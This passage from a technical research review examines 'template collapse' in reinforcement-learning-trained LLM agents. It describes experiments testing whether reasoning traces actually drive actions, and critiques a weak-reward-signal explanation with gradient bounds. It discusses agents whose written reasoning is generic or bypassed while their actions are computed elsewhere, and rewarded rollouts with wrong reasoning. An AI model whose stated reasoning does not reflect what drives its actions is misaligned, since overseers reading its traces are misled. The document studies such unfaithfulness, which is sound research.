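- The templated agent writes, in varying words, that it will get beside the box and push it to the target. It writes this for both grids, and its network works out the moves without putting them into words.
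- The bypassing agent writes the same specific plans as the healthy agent, but its network works out the moves directly from the grid, regardless of the text.

All three earn full reward. Retrieval accuracy would single out the templated agent, but it would be the same for the other two.

### Changing a fact in the input

In an input-change test, researchers give the agent two inputs that differ in one fact. This difference should change the agent's plan, so they check whether its reasoning and actions change to match. In natural-language processing, researchers call collections of such near-identical examples contrast sets.

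When the target moves from its place in grid A to its place in grid B, the healthy and bypassing agents change both their plans and their moves, while the templated agent changes only its moves. An agent that changed neither would be repeating a habit that happened to fit grid A.

The templated agent's wording varies between runs, so a difference between one trace for grid A and one for grid B doesn't show that its reasoning depends on the grid. Researchers could instead have someone read each trace without seeing the grid and guess where the target is. For the templated agent, the guesses would be right about half the time. This test resembles retrieval accuracy with two inputs, except that the inputs differ only in a way that matters for the puzzle. An agent could still pass by copying the grid into its trace.

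Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, ran a test of this kind on a small simulated file system. The agent had to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. They tested Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with about eight billion parameters, on 114 pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When the model reasoned first, its next command moved the file in 45 of the unlocked versions and none of the locked ones. Without reasoning, it moved the file in 18 unlocked versions and 4 locked ones. Reasoning therefore made the action depend more on the lock. In the other 69 pairs, the reasoning model moved the file in neither version, which isn't necessarily a failure because it may have had other useful things to do first.

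They also tested whether the model would revise an outdated conclusion. In 150 cases, the model's earlier notes correctly described a file's lock. The researchers then added an announcement that the lock had switched, without giving its new value. They scored the response from −1 to 1, where 1 means the model always changed its decision about the file to fit the new lock. Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 without reasoning and 0.33 with it.

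Even with reasoning, the model moved the file in 21 of the 75 cases where the switch had just locked it. In all 21, the file's lock had also switched earlier in the history. In a new comparison, these errors fell from 26 to 13 when Mouseli and Moayedi labeled each announcement with its position in the history. An agent that tries to use the events in its input can therefore still fail an input-change test because it loses track of them.

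Hiding information is another way to change the input. In *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *RAGEN*, hid an error message that a coding agent had already seen. The agent edited the file immediately in all nine trials when the message was visible. When it was hidden, the agent instead ran another command in all nine trials and got the same error again. The agent's action depended on the message, but the result does not show whether its reasoning did.

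Results are harder to interpret when there is no single correct response to the new information. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) placed complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In 97.54% of runs on AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would return the solution, but it called the command in only 0.53% of runs. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, three models found the solution in 79–81% of runs and used it in 37–50%.

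The researchers counted a solution as used if the agent's commands referred to it, so an agent that noticed the solution but decided not to copy it would count as having ignored it. More reasoning increased the use of solutions. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used 17.65% of the solutions it found at its lowest reasoning setting and 45.69% at its highest.

Researchers can also make a change that should have little effect on the plan. For driving agents, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (Song, Huai and colleagues, 2025) proposes slightly altering the car's recorded speed or past positions. If planning scores then drop sharply, the agent probably depends on exact patterns in those numbers rather than on the camera images or its reasoning. The test requires a standard for how much the plan can reasonably change, since a faster car should brake earlier.

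### Swapping the reasoning

In a swap test, researchers generate a trace for each of two inputs, pair one input with the other's trace, and see what the agent does. If the healthy agent receives grid A with its trace for grid B, it steps right and pushes up. This leaves the box against the top wall, where the player can no longer push it down, so the puzzle is unsolvable. The bypassing agent still solves grid A, and so does the templated agent, because the templated agent's trace for grid B contains nothing specific to grid B.

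The swap test therefore singles out the healthy agent, and the input-change test singles out the templated agent, so the two tests together identify all three.

In Mouseli and Moayedi's file system, Qwen3-8B behaved like the healthy agent. It moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs when given reasoning written for the unlocked version, and in none when it used its own reasoning. With the reasoning held fixed, there were at most two pairs in which changing the history affected whether the model moved the file.

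The newer Qwen3.5-9B gave a similar result on files whose locks never changed, but not on files whose locks had switched once. In 303 pairs with switched locks, it moved the locked file 7 times with its own reasoning and 12 times with the swapped reasoning. It moved the unlocked file only 12 times with its own reasoning, so the two traces rarely led to different moves. A swap reveals little when both traces lead to the same action, which is also why swapping has no effect on the templated agent.

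A swap can also work with only part of a trace. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gpt-oss-20b in a grid world where the agent must collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Each of 396 prompts contained the beginning of a trace from a different decision, and the model had to choose a move immediately. On average, it gave 60–67% probability to the move from the other decision and 13–17% to the move it had originally made in the prompt's own situation.

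The researchers also inserted one sentence stating that the model's second-choice move was correct. The model always switched to that move when the probability of the move it would otherwise have made was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

A model that follows a bare assertion may follow any specific text it receives, whether or not its own reasoning normally determines its moves. The templated agent, for example, might follow the healthy agent's trace even though its own traces never contain directions. To test whether an agent's own reasoning guides its actions, researchers should therefore swap traces that the agent itself wrote. They can then use another agent's traces to test whether text can still steer its actions. Forcing an immediate choice, as Okcu and colleagues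 did, also prevents the model from correcting for the mismatch.

### Cutting, corrupting and removing the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues studied how language models answer questions by cutting their reasoning traces short, inserting mistakes or replacing the text with filler. *TRACE* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that answers can stay the same after such changes, and infers that models often write the reasoning after settling on an answer. However, an unchanged answer shows only that the model didn't need the altered part of the trace, and it may still have needed the rest.

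The result of cutting a reasoning trace short depends on where the cut falls. Okcu and colleagues stopped the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move at each one. The average probability of the move it eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the trace to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through. Removing only the second half of each trace would have left about half of the moves unchanged, even if the first half had determined those moves.

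Changing a small part of the reasoning can also fail to reveal that a model's actions depend on it. When Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the statements about a file's lock in the model's reasoning, the move changed in just one pair, although swapping whole traces had changed the move in dozens. The rest of the trace still contained the model's plan. Likewise, a healthy Sokoban agent might still push right if researchers changed "the target is on the right" but left "so I will push right".

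Removing the whole trace avoids this problem but also removes computation, because a model can use the trace's tokens to process its input even if their content is irrelevant. Mouseli and Moayedi controlled for this by replacing the reasoning with an equal number of dots. The table shows how many attempts to move or delete a file broke the lock rule, out of all such attempts, across 400 prompts per model.

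| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| Dots | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from another episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Correct table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

The dots gave almost no benefit, so the content of the reasoning mattered. Correct facts alone weren't enough either, which suggests that the reasoning also helped the model work out what the facts allowed it to do. Researchers would expect a templated agent's own text to help no more than filler.

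Actions can depend on the reasoning without following its meaning. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examines DeepThinkVLA, a robot-control model trained with reinforcement learning. Removing the model's reasoning changed its actions 18.6% of the time, and replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed them 22.2% of the time. But correcting the reasoning did not measurably improve task success.

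*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) swapped the names of objects in another robot model's reasoning. The success rate fell from 97.3% to 76.5%, so the robot still completed most tasks. The researchers inspected five episodes, and in the two that failed, the robot acted on the object named in the altered text.

Any of these edits may produce text unlike anything the model saw in training, and that alone could change the action. A useful control is to swap in a trace from another attempt at the same input. If this changes the action as often as swapping in a trace for a different input, the swap itself probably matters more than the trace's content.

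Researchers also need to distinguish deleting an agent's earlier reasoning from preventing new reasoning. On 80 office, coding, security and web tasks, Wang, Luo and colleagues deleted an agent's reasoning from earlier steps, and its average score rose from 62.7 to 71.8. The agent still wrote new reasoning before each action, so this result does not show that reasoning was useless. Mouseli and Moayedi compared both changes. For Qwen3-8B, preventing new reasoning raised the rate of lock violations by 20.9 percentage points, while deleting earlier reasoning raised it by 0.5 points.

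Smaller experiments by Wang, Luo and colleagues suggest that the most recent reasoning can matter. In a test starting from one saved state, deleting that reasoning lowered the score from 0.872 to 0.760, a drop of 0.112. But two tests that deleted all earlier reasoning gave scores of 0.815 and 0.675, which differ by 0.140, more than that drop.

### Moving to an altered task

In a transfer test, researchers change the task but keep the skill it requires. In a grid puzzle, for example, they might give walls and boxes new symbols or make the grid larger. An agent should pass if it has learned how to solve the puzzle, but not if it has memorized which moves go with familiar grids.

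In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues ran transfer tests on half-billion-parameter agents. The best agent in one comparison solved 33.59% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, 31.64% of puzzles with new symbols and 6.64% of larger puzzles. The small drop with new symbols suggests that the agent had not just tied its moves to the original symbols. The large drop on larger puzzles is harder to interpret, because they may require more moves or more planning than a small model can manage. A fairer comparison would include the same model before training and an agent trained on large grids.

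Transfer tests can still reveal differences that don't appear on the original task. In another comparison, Wang and colleagues varied the number of rollouts per prompt while keeping the batch size fixed. Agents trained with four rollouts per prompt solved 20.70% of Sokoban puzzles, and those trained with one solved 19.53%. On FrozenLake, which neither had trained on, their success rates were 21.48% and 12.50%.

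An agent can pass a transfer test without input-dependent reasoning. *RAGEN* also includes a Bandit agent that trained on a choice between Teacher and Engineer, then succeeded every time on a choice between Librarian and Trader. In both pairs, the riskier-sounding profession had the higher average reward, so always choosing it would have worked. In Sokoban, too, an agent with templated reasoning passes if its network has learned a general way to find the moves.

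| Agent | Target moved | Its own trace for grid B used on grid A | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | Plan and moves change | Follows the trace and fails | Passes if its written steps still apply |
| Templated | Only the moves change | Solves grid A | Passes only if its unwritten method is general |
| Bypassing | Plan and moves change | Solves grid A | Passes only if its unwritten method is general |

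Changing the symbols would distinguish the templated agent from the bypassing one only if one had memorized its moves and the other had not. A transfer test shows how general an agent's method is, but not whether the method appears in the agent's text.

### Testing agents with template collapse

As of early October 2026, no one appears to have published any of these tests on agents diagnosed with template collapse. The transfer results in *RAGEN* predate the diagnosis, and *RAGEN-2* relies on passive measures to identify template collapse. The file-system and grid-world tests used general-purpose models that the researchers had not trained on those tasks. DeepThinkVLA was trained with reinforcement learning, but the published results don't establish whether its reasoning had become generic.

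Researchers could run the missing experiment on copies of a Sokoban agent saved at several points in training. They would need pairs of grids that differ only in the target's position, and repeated attempts at each grid. If the plans stopped changing with the target but the moves still changed, the agent would have lost informative reasoning but could still respond to the puzzle. If the moves stopped changing too, the collapse would have affected its behavior. Swapping the agent's own reasoning traces between grids at each point would show whether its moves had stopped depending on the text before the text became generic.

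## The weak-signal explanation

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to a weak reward signal. Their argument has three premises:

1. When a prompt's rollouts all earn similar rewards, the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is small.
2. The gradient of the regularizers (the KL penalty and the entropy bonus) does not shrink with it.
3. The regularizers push reasoning toward text that ignores the input.

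If all three hold, training on prompts with low reward variance should produce template collapse, and filtering those prompts out should help prevent it.

The abstracts for ICLR and ICML both give this account. The full paper adds chance as another possible cause, by splitting the update into three parts:

$$g_{\text{total}}=g_{\text{signal}}+g_{\text{task-noise}}+g_{\text{reg}}.$$

The signal comes from reward differences that reflect how good the rollouts were. The task noise comes from luck, either in the environment or in which rollouts the model sampled. The last part comes from the regularizers. When the signal is weak, either the regularizers or chance could therefore determine most of the update. These possibilities need different evidence, because only the regularizers push in a consistent direction.

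### Why similar rewards weaken the gradient

For a prompt x, the expected reward-driven gradient g is the average of A·s. Here A is a rollout's reward minus the prompt's average reward, and s is the gradient of the rollout's log-probability. To limit the length of g, take any direction u of length 1. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality states that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares, so

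$$|\langle u,g\rangle|=|\mathbb{E}[A\,\langle u,s\rangle]|\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[A^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\langle u,s\rangle^2]}.$$

A averages zero, so its mean square is the reward variance. The component of s along u is never longer than s itself. The inequality holds for every direction, including that of g, which gives

$$\|g\|\le\sqrt{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2}.$$

If the reward variance falls by a factor of 100 and the second term stays the same, the maximum length of the gradient falls by a factor of 10. Low variance guarantees a weak gradient, but the gradient can also be weak when variance is high, because the differences in reward may come from luck.

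A pass/fail reward with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.0475 at p = 0.95. The square root of the variance falls by a factor of 2.3 between these points, but the gradient can fall faster because the second term may shrink too. For example, if the success probability is a logistic function of a single parameter, the gradient is exactly p(1 − p) and falls by a factor of 5.3.

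Training estimates this gradient from a small sample. At p = 0.95, all 16 rollouts succeed 44% of the time, and in those cases the reward contributes nothing to the GRPO update. The same is true at p = 0.05, where all 16 fail 44% of the time. At p = 0.5, the chance that all 16 succeed or all 16 fail is about one in 33,000.

PPO behaves a little differently because its critic can give every rollout the same nonzero advantage, such as the +0.2 in the earlier example. With 16 rollouts, the update is then 0.2 times the average of the 16 vectors s. That average would be zero over infinitely many rollouts, but with 16 it is typically about a quarter as long as a single vector. PPO can therefore make a reward-driven update in a random direction even when the rewards don't differ.

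### How GRPO treats small differences

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which undermines the first premise. Rewards of 1.00, 1.01, 0.99 and 1.00 have a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the second rollout gets an advantage of about +1.4 and the third about −1.4. These are larger in magnitude than the +1 and −1 in the earlier example with two successes and two failures. After the division, the mean square of the advantages is 1 regardless of the reward variance, so the Cauchy-Schwarz bound no longer depends on that variance and allows a full-sized gradient unless the rewards are exactly equal.

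*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) considers a group of eight rollouts in which seven rewards are equal and one is slightly higher. The higher one gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, the same values as if one rollout had succeeded and seven had failed. If the differences are no larger than the noise in the rewards, chance can decide which rollout gets the positive advantage. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two rollouts, dividing by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference.

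*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for pass/fail rewards in large groups, the division changes the training objective from the success rate p to 2·arcsin(√p). The slope of the new objective is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.95, so the same small gain in success rate counts about 2.3 times as much at p = 0.95 as at p = 0.5. The division therefore offsets part of the weakening that the first premise describes.

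Small groups also distort the advantage. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) proves that, in groups with both correct and incorrect answers, GRPO undervalues correct answers on very hard prompts and overvalues them on very easy ones. If a prompt's success probability is one in a thousand, a success should get a normalized advantage of about 32, but the only success in a group of 16 gets 3.9. This weakens the signal from rare successes even without the regularizers.

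Wang and colleagues reply that GRPO's division amplifies noise. They prove a minimum for the error in the gradient estimate:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2\ge\frac{1}{G}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}\cdot\mathbb{E}\,\|s\|^2.$$

G is the number of rollouts, and σ² is the reward noise, the variance in reward when the environment scores the same rollout repeatedly. For a fixed σ², a lower reward variance gives a larger minimum error. But the reward variance includes the noise, so σ²/Var(R|x) can't exceed 1, which caps the minimum error. If the same rollout always earns the same reward, the minimum error is zero.

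The reply is reasonable, but it changes the explanation. Under GRPO, trivial differences between a prompt's nearly equal rewards can produce a large update. The regularizers would not dominate such an update, so the harm would have to come from noise.

Experiments in other papers fit the claim about noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained models with a dense, noisy reward for the quality of open-ended answers. Removing the division improved the answers' quality and diversity, but it had little effect where rewards were sparse and free of noise. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also found little effect when training a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with checkable answers. Four variants of GRPO, two of which dropped the division altogether, had average accuracies between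 0.497 and 0.537 after 80 steps.

### Whether the regularizers outweigh the reward

To test the second premise, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts by reward variance into six equal groups and measured the gradient norms in each. The norm of the reward-driven gradient rose with reward variance from each group to the next, while the norm of the regularizers' gradient stayed flat. Both algorithms in the comparison showed this pattern. This is good evidence that the regularizers' gradient does not shrink when rewards become similar.

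The paper is inconsistent about task gradients in the group with the lowest reward variance. According to the figure caption, "substantial task gradients persist" when reward variance is near zero, although they carry almost no useful signal. According to the main text, they "nearly vanish". The regularizers control the update if task gradients vanish, but chance or trivial reward differences may control it if they persist. GRPO's division and PPO's imperfect critic could each produce persistent gradients.

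A norm also measures only the length of a gradient. The regularizers' gradients could have the same length for every prompt but different directions, which could change the reasoning differently for different grids. To show that the regularizers' effect does not depend on the input, researchers would need to compare directions as well as lengths.

The regularizers may contribute little to the whole update even when they supply all of one prompt's gradient, because the optimizer combines all eight prompts. Suppose the regularizers contribute 0.1 per prompt, an informative prompt's reward contributes 1, and all contributions of each kind point the same way. If all eight prompts are informative, the regularizers total 0.8 and the reward totals 8, so the regularizers' share is 9%. If only one is informative, the reward total falls to 1 and the regularizers' share rises to 44%. The explanation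 therefore holds only if most of a batch is uninformative. That may happen late in training, since Wang and colleagues report that the number of prompts with zero reward variance rises as training goes on.

The optimizer could strengthen the effect. The paper uses Adam, which divides each step by a running average of recent gradient sizes. When gradients become small, this average falls and Adam enlarges the steps it takes on them. With the paper's settings, the average covers roughly the last 1,000 gradient steps, or 250 iterations, so the regularizers would gain influence slowly.

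### Whether the KL penalty erases input dependence

The third premise is the weakest. Wang and colleagues call both regularizers "input-agnostic", which could mean that they don't use the reward or that they push the model toward the same text for every input. The first is true, so both regularizers apply to good and bad rollouts alike, but it doesn't imply the second.

The KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model *for the same input*. If the reference model's reasoning depends on its input, the penalty does not favor generic reasoning at the optimum. The penalty could undo input dependence that the policy gained during training, but with no reward it would return the policy to the reference model and mutual information to its starting level.

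The paper's theorem that closeness to the reference model keeps mutual information stable, mentioned earlier, supports this objection. If the KL divergence is at most ε for every input, the mutual information can change by at most

$$2\big(\delta\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal Z|-1)+h(\delta)\big),\qquad \delta=\sqrt{\varepsilon/2},$$

where |𝒳| and |𝒵| are the numbers of possible inputs and traces, and h(δ) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ. The number of possible traces makes this bound very loose. For eight inputs, traces of 200 tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and ε = 0.01 nats, it allows a change of about 326 nats, although the mutual information cannot exceed 2.08. Wang and colleagues accordingly treat the result as qualitative.

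Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about the input minus the uncertainty that remains after reading the trace, which allows a tighter bound. Standard continuity bounds on the remaining uncertainty depend on the number of inputs but not on the number of possible traces. In the same example, they limit the change to about 0.4 nats. But the example assumes a divergence of only 0.01 nats over a whole trace, so even the tighter bound guarantees little once training has changed the model substantially.

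The training curves also suggest that the KL penalty does not cause template collapse. Mutual information fell in the run without filtering but stayed stable in the run with KL regularization. If the penalty erased differences between inputs, adding it should have made mutual information fall further.

### Whether the entropy bonus does

Wang and colleagues treat the entropy bonus separately, using the earlier argument that it rewards variety for each input but not differences between inputs. They call the resulting fall in mutual information "plausible" but do not prove it.

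A stronger version of the argument considers what the regularizers would do with no reward. The entropy bonus alone is largest when every possible text is equally likely for every input. Mutual information is then zero, but the text is a random string of tokens, not fluent boilerplate. If the KL penalty has weight α and the entropy bonus weight β, the best policy is instead

$$\pi^*(z\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

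With equal weights, this takes the square root of each of the reference model's probabilities and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the reference model uses one phrasing for grid A 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, with the percentages reversed for grid B. The square root turns odds of 9 to 1 into 3 to 1, so the percentages become 75 and 25.

| | Conditional entropy | Marginal entropy | Mutual information |
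|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.33 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.37 nats |
| Best policy with both regularizers and no reward | 0.56 nats | 0.69 nats | 0.13 nats |

The reasoning becomes more varied for each grid and depends less on which grid the agent sees, so it moves toward template collapse. This is the best theoretical argument for the third premise, and it depends entirely on the entropy bonus. But the example describes the end point of training without a reward, and a real run with a coefficient of 0.001 might stop far short of that point. The experiments don't clearly support the argument either, because the paper reports stable mutual information under entropy regularization too.

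### Whether collapse needs a regularizer at all

The KL penalty may not have been active in the runs that collapsed. The paper lists an entropy coefficient of 0.001 but no KL coefficient, and it follows the defaults of the earlier RAGEN software unless it states otherwise. RAGEN's *Configuration Files* documentation page lists the KL loss as off, with a coefficient of zero. If the collapsed runs kept those defaults, the entropy bonus was the only regularizer that could have contributed to the collapse. But the defaults may have changed between versions, and the paper labels its gradient measurements as covering both the KL and entropy terms.

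Wang and colleagues vary the strength of each regularizer but do not describe a run with both coefficients at zero, which would settle whether regularization is necessary for the collapse. If mutual information fell just as far in such a run, the regularizers could not be the cause. If it stayed high with the same prompts and reward variance, the weak-signal explanation would have much stronger support.

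Strengthening the regularizers also tests the weak-signal explanation. For a plain policy gradient, multiplying both regularizer coefficients by ten changes the balance between reward and regularizers exactly as dividing every reward by ten would. The explanation therefore predicts that mutual information falls as the coefficients rise. In the paper's comparisons, however, changing the coefficients affected conditional entropy more than mutual information. Very strong entropy regularization made training unstable and hurt performance, but these effects are not specific to template collapse.

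### The signal-to-noise theorem

The paper also offers a theorem about chance. It assumes that a rollout's reward is the sum of an average reward for that rollout, μ, and random noise with variance σ². It then defines the signal-to-noise ratio as the length of the true gradient divided by the typical error of an estimate from G rollouts, and proves that

$$\text{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt{G}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(R\mid x)}}{\sigma}.$$

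Wang and colleagues conclude that noise dominates the estimate when reward variance is low relative to reward noise. But reward variance can never be lower than reward noise, because it includes it:

$$\text{Var}(R\mid x)=\text{Var}(\mu\mid x)+\sigma^2.$$

The fraction in the theorem is therefore at least 1, and the upper bound is at least √G, which is 4 for 16 rollouts. Noise outweighs signal only when the ratio is below 1, so an upper bound of at least 4 cannot show that it does.

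The theorem is easy to repair. Noise with an average of zero adds nothing to the true gradient, so the Cauchy-Schwarz step can use the variance of μ alone. The result is

$$\text{SNR}(x)\le\sqrt{G}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{\text{Var}(\mu\mid x)}}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose 1% of the reward variance comes from real differences between rollouts and 99% from noise. With 16 rollouts, the original bound is 4.02 and the repaired bound is 0.40, so only the repaired bound shows that noise dominates.

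The repaired bound depends on the share of the variance that is signal, not on the total variance. Dividing every reward by ten cuts the reward variance by a factor of 100, but it shrinks the true gradient and the error in its estimate equally, so the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Low reward variance weakens the signal relative to the regularizers, but not necessarily relative to the noise.

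Neither bound is informative for Sokoban, the source of all the mutual-information values in the paper's tables. The paper lists Sokoban as non-stochastic, so the same sequence of moves on the same grid always earns the same reward. This makes σ zero and both bounds infinite. Sixteen rollouts still give an imperfect estimate of the gradient, but the bounds do not measure this sampling error.

Another theorem in the paper shows that if noisy updates are independent and each has a mean of zero, the squared distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 1,600 steps, the typical distance is 40 times the length of one step, compared with 1,600 times if every step pointed the same way. Random updates can therefore move a model a long way, but the theorem doesn't explain why they would lead to generic reasoning.

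### Adding noise to FrozenLake

Wang and colleagues tested the role of noise by raising the randomness of FrozenLake's transitions from 0% to 100%. Success rates fell both with and without filtering. They also report, without giving values, that conditional entropy rose and mutual information fell steadily as "environment and policy randomness" increased.

This fits the idea that noise weakens input dependence, but it does not test whether low reward variance does. Wang and colleagues say that the added noise inflates the variance. Because FrozenLake's reward is 1 or 0, noise could raise or lower the variance. The variance rises from 0.09 to 0.24 if noise cuts the success rate from 90% to 60%, but falls from 0.24 to 0.16 if noise cuts the rate from 60% to 20%.

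The noise also changes what the agent needs to work out. When every move is random, no plan can improve the agent's chances, so it loses nothing by ignoring the map, and a fall in mutual information would be a sensible response to the environment. Randomness in the policy is a separate problem. Sampling the model's words more randomly flattens its probabilities, which can raise conditional entropy and lower mutual information without any learning, as in the square-root example.

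### Training on one quarter of the prompts

In the most direct experiment, Wang and colleagues manipulated reward variance through the choice of prompts. They sorted the eight Sokoban prompts in each iteration by reward variance, divided them into quartiles, and trained Qwen2.5-3B four times, each time using only one quartile for updates.

| Quartile | Reported reward variance | Success | Mutual-information measure | Entropy |
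|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

Wang and colleagues describe both success and mutual information as falling monotonically, but success is slightly higher in the lowest quartile than in the third. The main difference is between the top two quartiles and the bottom two. They conclude that the experiment establishes "the full causal chain" from reward variance through gradient quality to input-dependent reasoning.

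It does show that the choice of prompts matters, unless the gaps are due to chance. The gap in success is probably real, since an earlier run with nominally the same settings as the highest quartile had a success rate of 22%. The mutual-information gap is less certain. The earlier run had a retrieval accuracy of 0.86, so if the quartile table also reports retrieval accuracy, two runs with nominally the same settings differed by 0.09, while the highest and lowest quartiles differed by 0.22.

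The quartiles probably differ in puzzle difficulty as well as reward variance. A solved Sokoban puzzle earns about 11 points more than a failed one, so a group of 16 rollouts with just one success or one failure has a reward variance of about 8. The reported variances are all lower than this, so they are probably averages over many iterations. If so, an average of 0.2 means that at most about one group in 40 had both successes and failures. The bottom quartiles would then consist almost entirely of puzzles that the model always fails or always solves. Given the low success rates, most are probably too hard for it.

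A model trained on these puzzles has few successes to learn from, which could explain its lower success rate without any contribution from the regularizers. The mutual information results would be evidence of collapse only if training lowered it, and the table has no row for the model before training. Training on the lowest quartile lowered mutual information if it started at about 0.95, but if it started at about 0.73, that training left it unchanged and training on the highest quartile raised it.

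The earlier run on the lowest-variance half of the prompts also fits the explanation only partly. Its success rate was 29%, compared with 17% for updating on all prompts. If low-variance prompts only added harmful pressure, removing the high-variance half should have made training worse. The run's entropy was high (5.31) and its retrieval accuracy was low (0.47), as the explanation predicts, but entropy for the lowest-variance quartile was only 1.87.

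### When the reward itself teaches a generic habit

On puzzles the agent always fails, Sokoban's reward still varies because each action carries a penalty. If half of the 16 rollouts fail after two actions and half after ten, the reward variance is about 0.17, within the range reported for the third quartile. The reward-driven update then favors taking fewer actions, whatever the grid looks like. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, it would weight this preference as heavily as a difference between success and failure.

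An agent that learned this habit would have little reason to describe the grid. Its reasoning could become generic on low-variance prompts because the reward favored the same behavior on all of them, rather than because the regularizers dominated. Wang and colleagues' experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. A quartile experiment without the penalty per action would help, since it would remove the pressure to act less but leave the regularizers unchanged.

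A weak reward signal can also lead to failures other than the fluent, varied boilerplate of template collapse. In the *CIGPO* run described earlier, every group ended up with zero advantage, and the model stopped following the output format.

Multi-turn training can also break down for other reasons. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces failures in two small models to the special tokens that structure a tool call. Training made these tokens too probable and mixed them up, until one model mostly opened a tool call and immediately ended its message. Using supervised examples to teach the models the correct format before reinforcement learning made training more stable, although the larger model still collapsed occasionally.

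## Rewards that judge only the outcome

An outcome-only reward depends on the agent's moves and not on its text, so a generic plan and a specific plan that lead to the same moves earn the same reward. Even large reward differences between rollouts might therefore not protect input-dependent reasoning, although the weak-signal explanation attributes template collapse to differences that are too small. *RAGEN-2* (Wang et al.) bases its theory on reward variance but acknowledges that sparse rewards cannot separate input-driven reasoning from templated reasoning that happens to succeed. Sokoban's dense reward doesn't depend on the content of the reasoning either, so the problem isn't limited to sparse rewards.

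### One advantage for every token

Suppose GRPO trains on four rollouts from one Sokoban grid, with a simplified score of 1 for solving the puzzle and 0 for failing.

| Reasoning | Result | Score | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plan for this grid | Solved | 1 | +0.58 |
| Generic plan | Solved | 1 | +0.58 |
| Wrong box position | Solved by luck | 1 | +0.58 |
| Correct plan, then one wrong move | Failed | 0 | −1.73 |

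The update reinforces the mistaken description as strongly as it reinforces the correct plan in the first row. It also makes every token of the correct plan in the last row less likely, because one later move was wrong.

Over many rollouts, such accidents cancel out if good reasoning leads to better moves. Suppose the agent writes a specific plan with probability q and a generic plan otherwise, and the two kinds succeed with probabilities p_s and p_g. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the average advantage of a specific plan is

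$$p_s-\big(q\,p_s+(1-q)\,p_g\big)=(1-q)(p_s-p_g).$$

If plans based on specific and generic reasoning succeed equally often, a reward that judges only the outcome favors neither. Something else, such as chance or the entropy bonus, has to cause the drift toward generic reasoning, so in this case the outcome explanation complements the weak-signal explanation.

The reward can also favor generic plans directly. A small model may often misread the grid, and a specific plan based on a misreading can lead to worse moves than a generic one. If specific plans succeed 20% of the time, generic plans succeed 30% of the time, and the agent uses each half the time, their average advantages are −0.05 and +0.05, respectively. Training would then make generic plans more common, even with a strong reward signal and no regularizer.

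Rollout length also affects the training signal each token receives. In its PPO and GRPO objectives, *RAGEN* divides each rollout's sum over tokens by its number of tokens. An advantage of +0.58 therefore contributes 0.029 per token in a 20-token rollout but only 0.0058 in a 100-token rollout. This reinforces each token more strongly in short successes, but it also penalizes each token less in long failures, so it does not always favor short text.

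PPO's critic could in principle detect a mistake in the reasoning. Suppose the critic predicts a reward of 0.6 before the agent mistakenly writes "left" instead of "right", and 0.3 afterward, but the agent succeeds anyway and earns a reward of 1. With the settings in both RAGEN papers (γ and λ equal to 1), the mistaken word gets an advantage of 1 − 0.6, or +0.4. With λ at 0, it would get 0.3 − 0.6, or −0.3. The papers' settings give less biased estimates when the critic is poor, but in this rollout they reinforce the mistake even though the critic's prediction fell after it.

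### Wrong reasoning that earned reward

*RAGEN* includes several rollouts in which wrong reasoning preceded a reward, besides the lucky box push described at the start. In one, a seven-billion-parameter model faced a Sokoban grid with a single box but wrote that it would move the box, then a second box, then the last box. Its moves on the third turn pushed the only box onto the target.

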